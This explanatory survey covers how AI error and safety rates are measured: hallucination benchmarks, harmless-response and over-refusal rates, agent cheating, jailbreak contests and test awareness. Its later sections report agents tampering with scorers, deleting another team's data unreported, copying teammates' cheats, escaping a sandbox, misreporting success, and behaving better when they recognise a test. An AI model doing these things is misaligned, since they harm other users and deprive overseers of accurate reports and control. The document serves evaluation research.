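| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5, which cut the share of wrong answers by 12 percentage points, but it also abstained less, which raised the hallucination rate. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate still, and it abstained or answered partially three times as often as GPT-5.5.

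Google's models improved almost entirely by declining to answer more often. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives the 88% rate for Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate was 38 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 4 Argon declined even more often, giving 5 fewer right answers and about 14 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

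If those two models could recall roughly the same facts, about three quarters of the answers that Argon withheld would have been wrong. If it had withheld Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers at random, under a third of them would have been wrong. So besides abstaining more often, Argon seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

### What changed when the questions changed

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company says it removed saturated questions and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and updated others that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

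The difference can be large. At the same reasoning setting, Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones, while its accuracy was 50% and 48%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was nearly the same on both, at 51% and 50%. A chart that joined the two versions would make it look as if Google had cut its model's hallucination rate by almost three quarters in a month, when the model had not changed.

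Removing easy questions doesn't explain Argon's lower rate, because questions that a model gets right are never counted in the denominator. The cause must be the other changes to the questions or the grading, which also switched to a different model after the launch. Corrected answer keys plausibly explain part of the difference, since a few faulty keys affect the rate much more for a model with 8 wrong answers per 100 questions than for one with 19.

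Version 1.1 also led to misleading headlines. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for Carbon only at its medium reasoning setting, and that rate is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Voss places the model among those that get at least 45% of questions right, so it gave false answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. If its accuracy was between 45% and 58%, it also abstained or gave a partial answer on 40% to 53% of the questions.

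The 58% is Carbon's accuracy at the high setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 11% at that setting. Together, these rates work out to about 5 wrong answers and 37 abstentions or partial answers per 100 questions. Carbon at this setting got 10 more questions right per 100 than Argon, and about 3 more wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads in both accuracy and net score, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12% wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 57%. Per 100 questions, it gives 21 more right answers than Carbon at the high setting and about 7 more wrong ones. Fable 5.2 is the better choice unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than about three times the benefit of a right one, in which case Carbon is better.

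The conditional rate can also rise when a model learns something. If Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one of the 9 questions in every 100 that it neither gets right nor gets wrong, it would make no new mistakes, but its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate in its overall Intelligence Index. Because the rate would rise by almost three points and accuracy by only one, the model's index would fall slightly. Developers could therefore raise the index by having the model withhold a correct answer, so it is safer to use the rate to describe models than to optimize for it.

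Replacing questions also has benefits. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored on average only 0.2 points lower on its public questions than on its private ones. If later models do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that will be a sign of contamination. Vectara, which runs another hallucination leaderboard, also replaced its test data after leading models bunched at the top. To follow progress across such a change, a tester has to run some of the same models on both versions, as Artificial Analysis did.

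### Citations checked against their sources

Short questions leave out much of what people ask of these models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers in conversations. It has 950 opening questions, called seed questions: 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

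For law, research and medicine, an automated grader splits each answer into claims, searches the web for evidence and reads the full text of sources, including PDFs. It checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether its content supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed this error.

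Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the grader checks them for code that installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. If it finds even one such fault, the whole response counts as a hallucination. The benchmark's average therefore mixes shares of claims with shares of responses.

To test the grader, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims. The grader agreed with their consensus on 97% of the references, but on only 88% of the judgments about whether the source supported the claim. This agreement is high enough to compare models with rates of 30% and 60%, but too low to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%.

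These are the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
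| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The paper's headline figure of about 30% is the best model's rate with search, and the same model's rate without search is twice as high. Newer models have since replaced both versions, so the size of search's effect may have changed. Search helped most with research and medicine. In two cells of the table, the rate was slightly higher with search, but those increases are small enough to be due to chance.

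Search eliminated most invented references, the kind of error behind the fabricated citations that lawyers have filed in court. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of claims that the source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT.

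Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results even though the grader could. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which may explain why GPT did worse. If so, some of Claude's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easier to read, and that advantage would be less useful to someone who needs the original research.

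A true claim can also fail if the model attached the wrong source to it. The 30% is therefore the share of Claude's claims that a reader could not confirm by following the citation, rather than the share that are false. For a legal brief or a literature review, that may be just as important.

In the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose over the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again in later ones. In programming, the rates fell, because the conversations usually narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

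More reasoning did not consistently reduce errors. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46% without reasoning to 29% at low effort, then rose to 34% at medium and fell to 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more opportunities for error.

### Recall and search as separate abilities

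In December 2025, Google DeepMind published FACTS, a set of tests that scores recall and search separately. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35% on recall and by 55% on search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy as 30.6% on recall and 73.2% on search. This shows that a poor score on recall need not mean a poor score with search, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of search by itself because the two parts use different questions.

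Recall still matters when a model can search, because the model needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP". A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" when the user obviously means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The search would return documents about the wrong subject.

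Models also guess more readily when they have a little information. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about made-up ones. The models abstained more often on the made-up items and hallucinated more often about the real ones. The researchers suggest that the training data contains enough about a real but obscure item to encourage a guess, but not enough for the guess to be right. Made-up names are therefore a poor test of whether a model will abstain when it can't correctly answer a question about a minor court case or a little-known paper.

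### Tools for lawyers and doctors

Several companies sell research tools that retrieve professional documents before a model writes its answer. The best-known test of them is a Stanford study of legal research products, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Those products are now old, so the range is best treated as a historical result.

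HalluHard partly updates the Stanford study, from which it takes 200 of its 250 legal questions. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 33.0% and 35.6% of their claims on legal questions. These rates are per claim, whereas the Stanford rates are per query. If each answer made five claims, each with an independent one-in-three chance of being hallucinated, 87% of answers would contain at least one hallucination. The real share would be lower, since errors tend to cluster. The models also searched the open web rather than a legal publisher's database, so the results don't show whether the commercial products have improved.

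Newer tests come closer to professional work. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has a benchmark in which agents draft legal documents. Artificial Analysis runs a version with 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas and checks every document against the task's source material. A document with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is the right standard for a lawyer who intends to rely on the whole document.

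In medicine, Artificial Analysis runs a 60-question test on long, fragmented patient records. An answer passes only if at least two of three model judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. MHB, a benchmark by Lu, Liu and colleagues, covers multi-turn medical conversations and the analysis of clinical case reports. On HalluHard's questions about medical guidelines, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 29.2% even with search, though many of its unsupported claims could be medically correct.

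These legal and medical benchmarks test models, while the Stanford study tested finished products, whose error rates also depend on their document collections, search methods and instructions. A hospital or law firm would have to test a product on questions from its own work to learn how often the product fails.

### Why one model can have very different rates

Results can differ widely between benchmarks, as they do for OpenAI's GPT-5. Fan and colleagues cite the first two figures below for earlier benchmarks.

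| Test | Task | What the figure counts | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Long answers on well-documented topics, without search | Claims | About 1% |
| SimpleQA with search | Short factual questions | All questions not answered correctly | 4.9% |
| HalluHard | Long answers with citations, without search | Claims and programming responses | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience | Hard questions from memory | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 81% |

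The LongFact figure is for the GPT-5 family and the others are for versions that reason before answering, but the figures differ far more between tests than between these versions.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. LongFact covers topics that are well documented on the web, while HalluHard and AA-Omniscience include, by design, material that few pages discuss. The gap also reflects different definitions of an error, since HalluHard counts a true claim as an error if its citation doesn't support it and the other three tests don't.

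The denominators also differ. With search, GPT-5 correctly answered all but 4.9% of SimpleQA questions. If it answered four fifths of that 4.9% wrongly and abstained on the rest, about 4% of all its responses would be wrong, but its conditional hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among questions it did not answer correctly, would be 80%.

Abstention accounts for another difference, and it makes a 4% rate on AA-Omniscience a limited guide to errors in long, cited answers. In that test, models are told to abstain when unsure, which is easier to do with a short question than with a request for a detailed answer with citations. Fan and colleagues saw far more abstention on short questions than in long answers, so a model that has learned to say "I don't know" when asked for a date may still fill a legal memo with claims that its sources don't support.

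## Tests for harmful and dishonest behaviour

Harmful replies are harder to identify than factual errors, which a grader can check by looking up the right answer. To judge whether a reply is harmful, the grader has to apply the developer's policy, and people may disagree about what it forbids. A model can fail by helping with a request it should decline or by declining one it should help with. Leading models now fail only a few percent of these tests, but failure rates have not fallen steadily. Several models released in 2026 handled plainly harmful requests worse than their predecessors.

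### How developers measure harmful output

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical design. Testers send the model single requests that violate its usage policy, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless response rate is the share of these requests that the model handles without facilitating the harm, either by refusing or by safely redirecting the person. The testers also send benign requests on the same subjects, and the over-refusal rate is the share of those that the model declines.

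Neither rate means much without the other. A program that refuses everything has a perfect harmless response rate, and a program that refuses nothing has a perfect over-refusal rate. These are the results for four Claude models, with Anthropic's margins of error:

| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, no system prompt | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
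|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 0.59% (± 0.05) | 1.54% (± 0.10) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 0.01% (± 0.01) | 0.59% (± 0.08) |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic's chat website, claude.ai, uses one that includes safety instructions. Programmers who connect their own software to the model can leave it out.

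Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.3% of the harmful requests, more than any other model in the table. On claude.ai, the system prompt cut its failures by a factor of 11, to 0.5%, which practically tied with Fable 5 for the lowest rate. However, it refused about one benign request in 300 with the system prompt, and none without it.

Looking at both rates also helps to explain a decline. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 helped with more harmful requests than Opus 5 but refused fewer benign ones, a difference that lower caution alone could explain. Lower caution is not enough to explain the difference from Fable 5, which also refused hardly any benign requests but failed on only 3.1% of the harmful ones. Fable 5.1 was worse than Fable 5 at telling the two kinds of request apart, at least by this test's standards.

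How much each kind of failure matters depends on how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose a service receives 1,000 policy-violating requests and 50,000 benign requests on sensitive subjects. At the rates in the table, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt would give 53 harmful replies and refuse no benign requests. With the claude.ai prompt, it would give about 5 harmful replies and refuse 170 benign requests. Whether the reduction in harmful replies justifies the added refusals depends on the harm involved, since preventing 48 answers about weapons would be worth far more than preventing 48 mildly inappropriate ones.

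The test's failure rates are higher than those of the finished product because Anthropic ran the test without the filters and monitoring used in production and graded the replies conservatively. In one case, the model declined to name a requested injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely. The grader failed many replies of this kind for their procedural detail, even though they discouraged drug use.

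### Conversations instead of single requests

A person can also approach a harmful goal gradually, so some tests use multi-turn conversations. Anthropic's policy experts describe a simulated user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. The appropriate response rate is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves acceptably throughout. This is stricter than scoring each reply separately, because one unacceptable reply fails the whole conversation.

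Each subject has its own grading rules, so a model with a rate of 90% on one subject and 95% on another isn't necessarily safer on the second. Some of these tests are also small. The new test on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, so one conversation changes the result by 0.6 percentage points. In this test, partial help counts as harmful even if the model stops before completing the request.

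Fable 5.1 did about as well overall as its predecessor in these conversations, but did worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Reviewers who read the transcripts found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Tests that consist of a single request cannot detect the second fault.

### Reversals between releases

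Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on some safety tests and worse on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5 on single requests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Its results on child safety and mental health were comparable to those of Opus 5.

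As an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. This result does look like a trade-off between helping with legitimate requests and refusing malicious ones.

Yet the same model has the best results so far on Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, which tests models in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or that exceed its instructions. Scores on this audit have not risen with every release either. Opus 5 set the previous record in July, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), and Fable 5.1 then scored slightly worse.

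The failure rate of OpenAI's models on one of the company's safety tests also fell and then rose. It was 2.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 3.7% for GPT-5.5, calculated from scores in *GPT 5.5* by the blogger Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz considers GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 99.8% too high for a realistic test. If that is right, the near-zero failure rate was partly due to easy questions.

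Progress can appear to reverse when a developer improves a test by adding a difficult subject. In August 2025, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Rates for later models reached about 99%. The next large model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 97.84%, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. But according to *Section 8*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card's appendix, the company had by then added a category for illegal and controlled substances. That category later caused most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

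New categories can't explain the whole pattern, because the Fable 5.1 card compares old and new models on the same updated test. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 differ by 2.3 percentage points, about three times the larger of their margins of error. More likely, training changes many behaviours at once. A model that learns to give fuller, more practical answers may also give them to questions about drugs. Similarly, the data mixture that gave Olmo 3 the best average performance made it worse at some individual tasks.

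These reversals make it unsafe to predict when failure rates will reach zero by extrapolating from successive models. But they don't show that the rates have a floor above zero. Fable 5.1's failures on claude.ai were a small fraction of its failures without instructions, so existing methods could have prevented most of the failures without instructions.

Results for honesty also vary. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But when a system prompt instructed it to assert something false that seemed to do little harm, it complied more often than other recent Claude models. With Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. Because these faults can change in opposite directions from one release to the next, a single "dishonesty rate" would hide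 the differences between them.

### How often agents cheat

Agents can be dishonest in their actions as well as their writing. An agent told to make a program pass its tests could fix the program or tamper with the tests. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking. It is a direct risk of benchmark-driven improvement, because rewarding an agent for passing a check also rewards undetected cheating.

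Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes three kinds of behaviour that count as cheating:

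- tampering with the scorer
- reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose
- crossing a boundary that the agent should respect

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The definition of misbehaviour here is broader than cheating on an exam, because it includes damage to other people's work.

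| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary very widely between models, and the drop from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can reduce cheating quickly. The ranking of the best models is less certain, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test can distinguish it from Grok 4.7, but only barely from Gemini 4 Neon.

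Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, and a model's cheating may be concentrated in a few of them, just as errors on easy questions cluster on particular prompts. Buyers therefore need the results by environment, which Gray Swan also publishes. The company pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, including some of the firms it ranks.

Other tests give very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and measured a rate of 0% for a Claude model. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. It also cites an audit of 731 runs by Claude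 Opus 4.8, in which the model was judged to have retrieved a known solution instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs.

These comparisons involve different models, so part of the spread could come from the models themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) isolated the effect of circumstances in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely did so when working alone. When the teammate's cheat was labelled as rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% still cheated.

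Agents also carried the habit over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence of how often the same agent will cheat in a team.

Graders miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a language model to review each run and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm the successful cheats its tool flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the tool missed.

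*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into its tasks, so that a program can record when an agent uses one. The program reliably detects the use of these planted shortcuts, but an agent could still find one that nobody planted.

The Decoder reports that every leading model UK AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway. The institute warns that more capable models may find more damaging cheats, so the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a tally of cheating runs, that incident would count the same as a skipped verification step.

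### Why persistent attackers see higher failure rates

Testers can measure how often a model produces harmful output on ordinary requests, on plainly harmful requests, or under deliberate attack. The rate is usually lowest on ordinary requests, because very few of them seek anything harmful. A harmless response rate comes from testing plainly harmful requests, which all violate the policy but whose senders make no great effort to get around a refusal. An attacker chooses the wording, learns from each refusal and can keep trying.

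If each attempt has the same independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the calculation behind pass@k, except that a success is now a failure of the safeguards. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make models break their rules. In the November 2026 contest, the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed on 0.3% of attempts, and the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on 11.4%. Gray Swan also gives a broader figure of 2.8%, from 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. With independent attempts, those rates would compound as follows:

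| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 11.4% | 70% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are can overstate or understate the risk from repeated attempts. Suppose attempts succeed 28% of the time on one forbidden subject in ten and never on the other nine. The average rate would be 2.8%, but even unlimited attempts would succeed on only a tenth of the subjects. The assumption can understate the risk because attackers improve with practice and some are much better than others. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants behind the 2.8% figure ever succeeded, so a determined expert would do better than that average.

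An earlier contest suggests that attackers who keep trying usually succeed. In spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time (Gray Swan, 2025). According to Towards AI's summary, nearly every agent failed within 10 to 100 attempts. Newer models resist better, but the contest still shows that a low success rate per attempt can coexist with failure by nearly every agent.

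Current systems can resist attacks for much longer when filters protect the model. Anthropic gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls per run, with feedback whenever the safeguards block it. In this test, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours to try to get Fable 5.1 to produce working cyberattacks. It never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone, but it did in four sessions when it also used a second, less capable model.

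In a separate test of 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Anthropic has found no jailbreak of the most severe kind for the model, but it does not expect its filters to be perfectly robust.

These results aren't comparable with the 94.67% harmless response rate, because the attack tests covered cybersecurity and harmful knowledge with the production filters on, while the harmless response test covered 16 subjects without them. A developer that reports a failure rate under attack should state which safeguards were active, how many attempts each attacker had and whether a success on any attempt counted. Without those details, "a 1% failure rate" could mean that one attempt in a hundred succeeded, or that attackers achieved one forbidden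 goal in a hundred after 400 attempts, which would show far greater resistance to attack.

### Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test

All of these rates apply to real use only if the model behaves there as it does in tests. A test scenario may contain clues that it is artificial, such as an implausible company or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that recognises these clues might behave better than usual, and the test would then understate its failure rate.

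The size of the bias depends on how often this happens. If a model recognises a share r of the test scenarios, then

measured rate = r × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

Suppose the measured failure rate is 1% and the model never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the scenarios as tests, its failure rate on the rest is 2%. If it recognises 90%, the rate on the rest is 10%, and the published 1% would understate the failure rate in use by a factor of ten.

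Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that altering the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. This supports the concern that models behave better when they recognise a test, but it also suggests that good behaviour in the tests did not depend entirely on recognising them. The experiment doesn't provide a correction factor for published rates, because the intervention may not have removed all of the awareness and may have had side effects.

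Reading a model's reasoning is a simpler way to check whether it recognises a test, but a model can recognise one without writing that it has. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning text, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

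A model that recognises a test may look either safer or less safe than it is. If it takes a scenario for a puzzle, it might use a shortcut that it would avoid in a customer's files, and the test would then overstate the risk. More realistic tests reduce errors in both directions. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledged that its testing still has limits.

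Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

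## Errors observed in systems people use

Records of real use rarely include correct answers to check against, and most mistakes go unreported. Researchers instead put their own questions to public products, grade samples of real conversations, or collect cases in which a mistake caused trouble. The rates they report range from 45% of news answers to fewer than one in 10,000 turns of conversation, largely because the studies count different things.

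### An audit of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits of public assistants. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public media organizations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, and their journalists graded the answers. The sample was 2,709 answers from the free consumer versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

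| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| Significant accuracy issue | 20% |

The last two figures appear in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. That headline is misleading, because 45% of answers had a significant issue but only 20% had a significant accuracy issue. The other 25% failed only for different reasons, such as a missing or misattributed source. A companion toolkit from the BBC/EBU team also counts refusing a legitimate news question and using an over-confident tone as faults. The 20% matters most to someone who wants to know what happened. A broadcaster might care more about the 31%, because a chatbot that attributes a false statement to the BBC damages the BBC's reputation.

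Gemini raised the overall rate considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing issues, compared with under 25% for the other assistants. If all four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three had significant issues in about 35% of theirs. Bringing Gemini down to that level would cut the overall rate by about ten percentage points, even if the assistants' factual accuracy stayed the same.

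The audit tested products as the public gets them, which few benchmarks do. But the broadcasters chose the questions, so the 45% figure does not measure how often the products fail on the questions people ask most. The graders' employers also had an interest in the result, since the EBU and its members were pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism. After an earlier BBC study, The Decoder suggested that independent reviewers and a comparison with human mistakes would make such research more useful.

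The earlier study, from February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. The comparable figure in the EBU study was 37%, so the assistants improved within months. The 45% figure therefore applies to the assistants as they were in 2025, and the EBU has said it wants to continue the research on a rolling basis.

Forum AI audited four chatbots in 2026. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of answers about foreign policy, and that ChatGPT did so in 51% of its answers. These figures can't extend the EBU's series, because a statement that cites RT can still be true.

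Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* also used paired prompts, which can reveal a fault that is hard to see in a single answer. One prompt contained the claim that voter ID laws protect democracy, and another contained the claim that they threaten it. ChatGPT switched sides to match the prompt, and Grok took the same side both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both claims without endorsing either.

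### The same questions every day

An auditor who asks each question only once cannot tell whether a wrong answer is a lasting fault or an occasional one. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, therefore asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it did this for ten weeks and graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The fact checkers assessed factual accuracy, use of sources, whether the information was current, consistency, and balance on questions that matter to democracy.

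The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, although the report's title refers to answers that changed from one day to the next. In one of these cases, a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

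Suppose a chatbot answers a question wrongly on 7 of 70 days. A tester who asks only once has a 90% chance of getting a correct answer and missing the error. Testing every day would reveal the error and help identify its cause. Seven wrong days in a row suggest an outdated source or a faulty version that someone later fixed, while seven scattered days suggest chance variation in the model's output.

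Seventy answers about voter ID give a good estimate of the error rate on that question but very little information about other questions. Repeating the questions doesn't make them more representative, and 22 questions are too few to estimate a general error rate.

### Factual errors in ChatGPT traffic

Developers can sample the questions people actually send. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company ran four models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A language model with web access then checked the factual claims in the answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the card, gives these results:

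| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The 4.8% is the share of GPT-5-thinking's answers that contain at least one major error, while the share of incorrect claims also includes minor errors. The model made about 7.5 claims per answer, and 4.5% of them were wrong, or roughly one incorrect claim for every three answers. Most of these errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

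Many users would have seen a higher error rate than the one in GPT-5-thinking's row, because ChatGPT at launch answered most questions with the faster GPT-5-main. That model made a major error in about one answer in nine.

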